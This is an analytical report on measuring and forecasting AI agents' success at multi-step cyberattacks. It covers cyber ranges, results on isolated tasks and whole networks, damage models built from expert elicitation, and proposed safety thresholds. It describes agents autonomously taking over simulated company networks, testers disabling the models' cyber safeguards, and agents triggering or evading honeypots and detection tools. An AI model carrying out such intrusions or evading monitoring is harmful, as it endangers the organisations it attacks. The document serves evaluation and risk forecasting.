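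The number of flaws also matters. An attacker needs only one working exploit at each boundary, while a benchmark averages over many flaws. Take the 13 sandbox escapes that Anthropic reported in Chrome. If a model could turn each into a working exploit with a probability of only 20%, and the outcomes were independent, it would succeed with at least one of them 95% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹³ ≈ 0.95

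A model that gets better at finding flaws can raise a link's success rate even if it is no better at exploiting any particular flaw. But if a single defence blocked either all 13 exploits or none, that rate would stay at 20%, as in the earlier example of ten identical laptops.

Benchmark rates can also overestimate how often an agent would succeed in a real attack. Test designers give the agent a flaw they know is real, and usually one that already has a fix. A model whose training data includes discussion of that fix may do better than it would on a new flaw. An attacker who doesn't start with a known flaw has to search for one first, and may spend weeks on flaws that turn out to be unusable.

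Finally, a rate for building a link means little without a budget. Suppose a team searches for three links in parallel, and that each takes six days on average, with the same chance of success every day. The probability of having all three after *t* days is

*P*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*t*/6))³

The success rate is then 25% after six days, 65% after 12 and 95% after 24, so forecasters could correctly report very different rates for the same team depending on how much time they allow. A benchmark that stops each attempt after a few hours may record a failure where a patient attacker would eventually have succeeded. Published chains make teams look more successful than they are, because the reports usually include the time spent on the success but not on targets the team gave up on.

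## AI agents attacking whole simulated networks

Testers who use a cyber range put an agent into a simulated network, give it a goal, and repeat the attack several times from the same starting point. They count failures as well as successes, which reports on published exploit chains rarely include, so the share of runs that reach the goal directly measures the end-to-end success rate. Most of these measurements so far are for undefended networks.

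### How a range scores an attack

Designers usually divide the attack into steps they can check, such as getting access to a certain machine, and may name the most important ones as milestones. They also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) the model can read and write during a run. After each run they can report whether the agent reached the goal, how many steps it completed and how many tokens it used.

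The completion rate is closest to what a forecaster wants, but it is coarse. With ten runs, it can change only in jumps of 10 percentage points. The average number of completed steps gives partial credit, so it shows progress sooner. However, it counts easy and hard steps equally and depends on how the designers divided the attack. If they split an easy early step in two, every agent's average would go up.

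### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. According to AISI, the network has about 20 machines in four segments, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a route for it to find.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in the 3 of 10 runs mentioned earlier, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. AISI's April results for the model include three percentages that are easy to confuse:

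| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Success on isolated expert-level challenges | 73% |
| Average share of the 32 steps completed | 69% (22 steps) |
| Runs that took over the whole network | 30% |

Mythos Preview's three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, compared with 32 for the finished ones. If the steps came in a fixed order and were all equally hard, an agent that finished 30% of its runs would average only about 12 steps in the runs it failed. Mythos Preview got further than that, so the hardest steps probably come around the middle of the attack or later, although ten runs are too few to be sure.

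Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, averaged 16 steps and never took over the network. The best model averaged six more steps and took over the network in three runs out of ten.

Opus 4.6 looked much stronger on isolated challenges. RAND had earlier tested whether chatbots from August 2025 helped people with offensive cyber tasks. Even with eight hours, both novices and technically skilled users almost never solved the harder challenges, and the uplift from AI was not statistically significant. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each one in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no real cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

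The newer models could also act for themselves instead of advising a person, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from newer models and how much from this autonomy. RAND's results are good evidence that a novice can now succeed at some isolated steps for a few dollars, but weaker evidence that a novice could take over a company's network, since Opus 4.6 got only halfway through a weakly defended one.

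Sperisen and colleagues also saw one agent save time and money by building on a different model's earlier work on the target. Real attackers could benefit in the same way if a company only partly cleans up after an intrusion. Testers have to reset a range completely between runs, or later runs will start partway along the chain and inflate the measured success rate.

AI agents do worse on whole networks than a forecaster would expect from their results on isolated tasks, even after allowing for the length of the work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest isolated tasks, which take a human expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens for each. A newer version of the model had 40 times as many tokens for The Last Ones, a simulated network that takes an expert about 20 hours, but still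 failed 4 of its 10 runs.

The same gap appears in comparisons between models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI's tests of models whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, on The Last Ones. A forecaster who used isolated tasks to estimate how far freely available models lag behind the leaders would therefore underestimate the lag in whole attacks.

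### How results change with compute

Results on a range also depend on how many tokens testers let the agent use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots performance against tokens used instead of reporting a single score. Its data include AISI's results on The Last Ones and on 71 isolated cyber challenges. On the isolated challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

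On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving at a low level, and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a 32-step range with five or ten runs, one more step in a single run would exceed that limit, so Mythos Preview's unfinished runs seem to have completed no further steps in the second half of their budget. Doubling the budget again would probably have achieved little unless the testers also changed something else, such as the software around the model.

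The older version of Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a run failed because the agent was stuck or because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget can fix only running out of tokens, and an attacker may have more money than the testers did. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular similarly recommend large token budgets for testing recent models.

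McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models solved more of the isolated cyber challenges, solved them more consistently and used fewer tokens. They could not do the same analysis for The Last Ones because it is a single task.

An attacker with a fixed budget can spend it on one long run or several short ones. On benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the budget across separate runs helped least when the environment kept the results of the agent's earlier actions. A network keeps those results too, so one long attack run would probably do better than several short ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which restarting a chain wastes the progress already made. Restarting still makes sense when a run is truly stuck.

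### Zero Energy

By late 2026, The Last Ones had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

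The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that watches for malicious activity on each machine. AISI told the agents only their objective, which was to gain administrator control of the research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

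| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and many headlines used those figures. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects to coverage that compared the five-hour attack with the five months AISI spent building the network, because attacking and building are different tasks. Nobody has published how long human experts would need for Zero Energy.

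Twelve successes in twelve runs on the Zero Energy network are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That range accounts only for chance variation between runs on one network. An agent that finds a reliable way through this network will succeed nearly every time, but it might fail every time on another network of similar difficulty. For a forecast about companies in general, the twelve runs are therefore closer to one observation than to twelve.

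GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that performance on one range can be a poor predictor of performance on another. The Decoder reports that this model had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But it failed every run on Zero Energy, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Newer models solved Zero Energy every time. A forecaster could not have extrapolated a trend from GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero. Partial credit could have helped, but it is harder to award on a range with no planted route, because the designers have no fixed list of steps to check.

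GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of its successful runs would have counted as failures under the 50-million-token limit that AISI used for its expert-level challenges in April.

AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, describes the agents forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This suggests that their success didn't depend only on recognising known weaknesses, so a defender can't assume that removing those weaknesses would have stopped the attack.

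### Caveats to the Zero Energy result

Several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a well-defended company, and others made it harder. AISI lists most of them itself. The effects in the right-hand column are likely directions, since nobody has measured them:

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards | Higher than in public use |
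| No people or AI systems responded to the attack | Higher |
| AISI turned off some Windows protections that worked poorly in the simulation | Higher |
| The machines had only the security updates from before September 2026 | Higher |
| A misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position | Higher |
| The goal was narrow | Higher than for an attack that must also steal data or cause damage |
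| The agents had no internet access | Lower |
| No human expert steered the agents | Lower |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Could be either |

The safeguards matter because most people can use only the public version of a model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and vets people who want broader access. The 12 successes are an estimate of what the model can do for someone who has got past those barriers. Getting past them is a separate step, and AISI's test doesn't measure how likely that is.

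Because of the router error, the agents could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, although they had no login details. AISI treats this as equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold, so Zero Energy measures the probability of taking over the research systems given a foothold. If an agent could get a foothold in only one company in five, its end-to-end success rate could be at most 20%, even with a perfect score on the range. In the next version, AISI plans to test getting a foothold and taking over from one separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

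Even so, AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human partner could all improve on it. That description is fair for this environment, but the result is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because adding a competent security team could greatly lower the rate.

### Results from more than one network

A benchmark with several networks better shows how much success depends on the target. Irregular bases its CyScenarioBench scenarios on real incidents, but it builds new environments and keeps them private so that models can't have seen the solutions in training. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, each scenario follows an attack tree, and some include simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, or monitoring tools that react to the attacker.

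Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares results on these scenarios with results on isolated tasks:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The success rate on whole scenarios more than doubled, although no isolated score rose by more than 15 points. Compounding across steps would produce this pattern. In a scenario with 21 equally difficult steps, for instance, raising the success rate on each step from 94% to 97.5% would raise the success rate on the whole scenario from 27% to 59%. The whole scenarios could also show progress that the isolated tests of network attacks and exploitation could hardly register, because scores on those tests were already near the maximum.

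GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. If each scenario counts equally, its 59% average over all ten means about 66% on those nine. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol's later average of 27% would mean roughly 42% on the scenarios it could solve, though the set of scenarios changed between the tests. GPT-6 Astra seems to solve more scenarios than GPT-5.6 Sol and to solve them more consistently.

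Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But the same model completed Zero Energy, which AISI calls hardened, in every finished run. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular's conclusion covers tests against individual products as well as networks, and Zero Energy had some protections turned off. Since "hardened" has no standard meaning, forecasters need to know which defences were running.

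Researchers at Fudan University in China built an open benchmark with eight company-like networks and 156 internal machines. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, tested six AI systems in two parts. In one, the agent had to find and exploit 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications, which are a common way into a company. In the other, it started from an entry point and had to spread through the internal network. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the Codex coding agent, achieved these success rates:

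| Part of the attack | Little information | Detailed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Internal networks | 31.7% | 46.3% |

Multiplying 16.1% by 31.7% would not give the chance of a complete attack. As with browser exploits, an attacker may need only one way in, so the chance of entry could be far above 16%. But an agent that completes a third of the tasks inside a network may not reach the machine that matters. Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve the structure of a whole attack, but the two parts have separate scores, so a forecaster still has to guess how to combine them.

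GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, so the rates for current leading models are probably higher. In AISI's tests, it took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's modest score on AgentCyberRange therefore suggests that many of the networks there are harder than The Last Ones, or at least less suited to AI agents.

### Where runs stall

At its most detailed hint level, AgentCyberRange gave the agent a map of the internal network and named specific known vulnerabilities, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the internal tasks. It therefore had trouble using weaknesses in the right order or carrying access from one machine to the next, as well as finding weaknesses in the first place. Liu and colleagues report that agents missed hidden parts of web applications, got different results in repeated runs and failed to complete multi-step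 chains.

Irregular looks for similar failures in its scenarios. An agent may lose track of what it has learned, take the wrong branch, pursue a plan that cannot work or fail to fix a problem it has caused. It may also act on a false belief about the network, such as that it controls a particular machine. Irregular says its measurements of how these errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

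When an agent fails at an early step, its success rate on later steps is unknown, not zero. For example, AISI's range Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the range, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so those runs didn't test its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

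### What ranges leave out

Most ranges have no active defenders. The Last Ones had no one watching the network and no defensive software, while Zero Energy had automated protection but no one to respond. The usual step count doesn't account for the fact that a security team can remove an intruder who has already completed many steps.

Speed would matter much more against such a team. If the defenders noticed the attack at its start and needed 24 hours to shut it down, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have been too slow, going by the median times on Zero Energy. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would have finished in time. This difference doesn't show up in their success rates because both models succeeded in every finished run on the undefended range.

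Ranges also rarely penalise an agent for raising alarms, so its behaviour there may not show how quietly it could work. Counting alarms could therefore make agents look easier to catch than they would be if they had reason to hide. However, some evidence suggests that current agents are not naturally stealthy. Some of the networks in AgentCyberRange contain host defences or honeypots, which are decoys that reveal an intruder. Agents often triggered the decoys and left warning signs, though they sometimes changed their attacks to get past the defences. In Irregular's isolated tests, avoiding detection was the only skill that did not improve noticeably between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

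Without real users, a range can be harder to attack, because tricking employees is one of the most common ways into a company, or easier, because no employees are there to notice and report odd messages. Irregular's simulated employees vary in how security-conscious they are, but nobody knows how closely their reactions match those of real people under an attack by AI.

Real networks are also much less tidy than simulated ones. They contain old machines, forgotten accounts and exceptions made years ago, which give an attacker more routes but also more dead ends and more ways to break something by accident. Zero Energy had none of these. It also ran entirely on the company's own machines, which AISI describes as unusual today because most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins. A success rate on Zero Energy could therefore overestimate an attacker's chances against a well-run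 company with good cloud security and underestimate them against a neglected network of the same size.

Sperisen and colleagues add that tests of attackers alone leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. A company could run the same kind of agent against its own network and fix the weaknesses it found before an attacker arrived. Ten runs would cost about $1,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, not including the staff time needed for repairs.

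## From chain probabilities to forecasts of harm

An end-to-end success rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. A government or company deciding what to do about a new AI model usually wants to know how much damage attackers will do with it, which also depends on how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much each success costs the victim. The most detailed public effort to combine these factors is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates how much AI adds to the expected damage from each.

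### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Every model multiplies four numbers:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the factors separately in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* because AI can increase risk in different ways. A tool that writes convincing emails might make each attack more likely to succeed, while one that automates tedious work might let the same gang attack more companies.

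The scenarios cover attackers from amateurs to the best-resourced states:

| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateurs | Phishing, then altering invoices |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords; stealing login details to sell |
| Criminal groups of about ten | Flooding a company's services with traffic; ransomware at a small company; ransomware at a large company |
| Leading cyber-capable institutions | Cutting off power from a small electricity network; the same for a large one |
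| Top units of leading states | Spying on a weapons and aerospace contractor |

The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The nine scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of cyberattacks, and the share in which AI turns out to help is not very informative.

Murray and colleagues used ATT&CK tactics as the steps of each attack instead of building an attack graph. They thought that a graph of one "typical" network would miss the variety of real ones, and that experts could not estimate all the probabilities a graph needs. The drawback is that each question covers more. An expert has to give a single probability for all the lateral movement in an attack, however many times the attacker moves and however much easier it gets after the first time.

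### A worked example: ransomware at a small company

In the scenario the researchers publish in full, groups of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing application. They steal data, encrypt files and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives the attackers no significant help.

To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", the gangs and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attack companies like these, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

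The number of attempts was harder to estimate. From staff time, the researchers estimated a limit of about 150 a year for each group. They estimated 350 from reported successes and 400 from the income needed to keep a group together, and settled on 200. The higher two figures rest on an assumed success rate of about 10%, because the public record contains successes but few failures. If the true rate were lower, the same number of successes would imply more attempts. The estimates of attempts and success rate therefore rest partly on the same evidence, although the final calculation multiplies them as separate factors.

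Next come the steps. The researchers treated reconnaissance and the gathering of tools as certain to succeed, and left out defence evasion because the other steps already account for it. These are their baseline estimates for the rest:

| Step | Most likely success rate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution (running the attacker's code) | 50% | 20–90% |
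| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery (mapping the network) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection of data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration (sending the data out) | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact (encrypting files) | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4%. This applies only to companies where the attackers' scans have already found a vulnerable application, so it is not the risk to small companies in general.

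The damage per success is about $0.8 million. Most of this is an average of $650,000 for recovery and lost business. The other $165,000 comes from assuming that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000. The expected damage is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The uncertainty about attackers matters more here than the uncertainty about any one step. Increasing the number of groups from 1 to 40 raises the total damage from about $10 million to $410 million. Raising the success rate for execution from 50% to 90%, the top of its range, would less than double it. Perfect success at every step would multiply the damage by about 16, but the formula doesn't limit the number of attackers or attempts.

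As a check, the researchers scaled up the groups' ransom income to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024. This suggests the model gets the scale of ransoms roughly right, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in this scenario.

### From benchmark scores to damage

To add AI to the baseline, Murray and colleagues needed a measurable stand-in for a model's ability. They considered about two dozen benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real vulnerabilities from bug-bounty programmes. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The experts estimated how likely those attackers would be to succeed at a step such as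 lateral movement, given that they had succeeded at the step before.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. A single scenario had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round. The researchers had the resources to do this only for ransomware at a small company.

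For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger rise in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large.

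Human and simulated experts gave similar answers about the steps of the chain, but they disagreed about the factors that can multiply the damage without limit, which matter more. Neither group was fully reliable. One human expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was three times lower. The simulated experts sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less.

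A Bayesian network links the benchmark scores to the success rates and the other factors. The researchers ran it with Monte Carlo sampling, drawing random values many times and recording the spread of the results. For each run, they picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. Mixing them with an optimist's low ones would make very large totals look rarer than the experts' views imply.

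For the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' answers gave these totals:

| AI capability | Most likely damage per year | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task used | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is almost the same as the baseline's $102 million, but the two figures are calculated differently, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of most likely values, while the new figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average must be well above its peak. The width of the ranges is more informative. For the October 2025 models, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom.

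### What the models found

Expected damage was higher with October 2025 AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware at large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons for the decreases. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same. The method therefore caused part of the decrease, and the same flaw may have hidden some of the increase in other scenarios.

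None of the four factors dominated in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The paper's summary lists execution, impact and initial access as the steps where AI helped most, and its detailed results add lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied a lot between scenarios, and in some the estimated success rate for initial access fell.

This ranking partly reflects how much room each step had to improve. The researchers divided the credit using the logarithm of the factor by which each step's success rate rose, so a step that goes from 40% to 80% gets about seven times as much credit as one that goes from 90% to 99%. A step that attackers already complete 90% of the time therefore cannot get much credit, however good AI becomes at it.

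Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI's abilities, whatever safeguards its developer has added. They also hold defences constant because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage.

The capability levels are also out of date. The best models of October 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. By July 2026 the top Cybench score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who rejected it as a measure for that reason. For BountyBench they cite a best result of 5 tasks in 47, about the level SaferAI had used, but models that can take over whole simulated networks would probably score higher now. SaferAI's estimates for a model that solves every task are probably now more accurate than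 its estimates for October 2025. But its method gives any two models that solve every task the same expected damage, even if one is far more capable.

### Turning models into thresholds

AI companies' safety policies usually set capability thresholds beyond which the company must add safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed these policies in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They object that many thresholds depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and often treat risk as yes-or-no. Many also don't specify what a new model should be compared with. If a company compares each model only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one without crossing a threshold.

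A few companies have used numbers in their policies. Magic's policy refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. Under an early version of OpenAI's policy, a model would have counted as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this test.

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds based on probabilities of harm, calculated with Bayesian networks that combine test results, incident data and expert opinion. The modeller can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of trials, using more trials for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks an agent will complete some step 60% of the time, and the modeller counts this as 12 successes in 20 trials. If testers then see 3 successes in 10 real trials, the new estimate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The expert's estimate has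 less influence as test results accumulate.

The paper does not propose a specific threshold. It illustrates the approach with phishing, and suggests starting with small networks that answer narrow questions.

Anterola and colleagues do propose one. Under their lowest threshold, a developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed all of The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs fixed in advance. Formally, the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate has to be above zero. With the kind of interval they chose, this is equivalent to completing the attack in at least one run.

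The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of crossing it in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would prefer fewer runs, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the number.

Jackson and colleagues criticise this sort of yes-or-no threshold, while Anterola and colleagues defend it as easier to audit. No model before 2026 had completed the range, so the first completion marks a real change in ability, and nobody has to argue about whether 5% or 10% is the right limit. The threshold seems reasonable for deciding when to look more closely at a model, but the leading models can now all be expected to pass it, so the proposal's higher thresholds matter more. They cover the independent discovery of vulnerabilities and complete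 intrusions against hardened targets, but how to test for such intrusions is not yet settled.

They also calculate what public access to a model like Mythos Preview might cost. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware at large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year before AI, and a further 10% because of it. Each extra attempt succeeds 60% of the time and does $4 million of damage:

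50,000 × 0.1 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% is the newer Mythos Preview's completion rate on The Last Ones, where the agent starts inside an undefended network. Using that rate unchanged therefore probably overstates the damage by a wide margin. For comparison, SaferAI's baseline success rate for a much smaller kind of target was 6.4%.

Extra damage across all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year, but only about $18 billion of it depends on completing chains like the one in the range. Most of the rest comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and invoice fraud. By the same calculation, a model that had never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion a year. This tends to support Jackson and colleagues' warning that a focus on spectacular end-to-end attacks can distract from gradual changes in ordinary ones.

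Anterola and colleagues stress that these inputs are their own assumptions and that the threshold doesn't depend on them. They also leave out any benefit defenders get from AI. If defensive AI prevented half of the extra damage from low-skill crime, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

They assume that publishing a model's weights would cause twice as much damage as public access through the developer's own service, because users could remove the safeguards. To bring the damage estimate below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. The dollar figures could be badly wrong, but the calculation is useful because it shows that an auditor would have to measure how often attackers get through identity checks, evade monitoring or steal an approved user's account.

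### Extrapolating time horizons

Forecasters can also leave harm aside and project capability from past trends. AISI does this with the time horizon at 80% reliability, using isolated cyber tasks and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a large margin.

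The choice of doubling time makes a big difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models behind SaferAI's October 2025 benchmark levels, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in AISI's tests. From that starting point, the two estimates imply:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 months |

By May 2026, about seven months later, Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Even the faster trend would have predicted this more than a year too late. This check is rough because it starts from one model instead of AISI's fitted curve and uses only six tasks.

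AISI did not present the curve as a prediction, but the February estimate looked solid by the usual tests. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months. A trend can fit past results well under every reasonable choice of data and still fail to predict the next model's performance. Two errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters should allow for faster progress than the latest fit implies, but they are too few to show how much faster.

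AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The human times are also somewhat uncertain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others.

Whether Mythos Preview's cyber abilities were overhyped may depend partly on which ability one measures. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, examined the question in 2026. As Anterola and colleagues report, they estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits, but found its advantage at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget less clear. A forecast for a whole exploit chain has to account for both abilities.

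A horizon forecast also describes the best model testers can access, while many attackers will use older or freely downloadable models. If downloadable models trailed by one doubling time, their horizon would be half as long. AISI's comparison of DeepSeek's model with Anthropic's suggested that the lag may be greater for whole networks than for isolated tasks.

Extrapolation requires far fewer assumptions than SaferAI's models, and forecasters can soon check whether it was right. But it predicts only when AI agents will reach a capability. To forecast damage, a forecaster still has to estimate how many people will use the capability, whom they will target, and how successful they will be against real defences.

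### Is it better to ask experts directly?

Some critics doubt that breaking the forecast into steps helps. They would instead show cybersecurity experts the AI model, along with everything known about it, and ask how much damage it is likely to do in a year.

They first argue that a gang's chance of moving through a company's network (lateral movement) is hard to estimate from its AI's ability to solve a certain capture-the-flag puzzle. Murray and colleagues concede that neither of their benchmarks fits lateral movement well. They also used Cybench for ransom negotiations, because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well the attackers could encrypt a victim's files. An expert who had read a full report on the model would know much more than its score on either benchmark.

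The critics' more serious complaint is that multiplication leaves out how people react. In the small-company scenario, each gang takes about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If AI doubled the success rate, each would take $4.2 million, which might attract new gangs or persuade existing ones to attack more often. Companies losing more money would spend more on security, the easiest victims would already have been hit, and governments might step in. Experts can account for these effects if they are asked about total damage rather than one step, but a model that multiplies fixed factors leaves them out unless someone builds them in.

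The modellers reply that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. Two people asked about "damage from this model" may be imagining different attackers and victims, so their disagreement reveals little. The modellers also cite older research in which people estimated the parts of a problem better than the whole, though they accept that this may not carry over to AI. A single total would also not show which factor was responsible for the risk, or which kind of test would reduce the uncertainty most.

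The critics seem right not to be persuaded by easier agreement. They argue that if experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, the real dispute is over how to combine the steps, which the modeller has decided for them. SaferAI's results are consistent with this, since its experts varied most on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, where the reactions of criminals and defenders matter.

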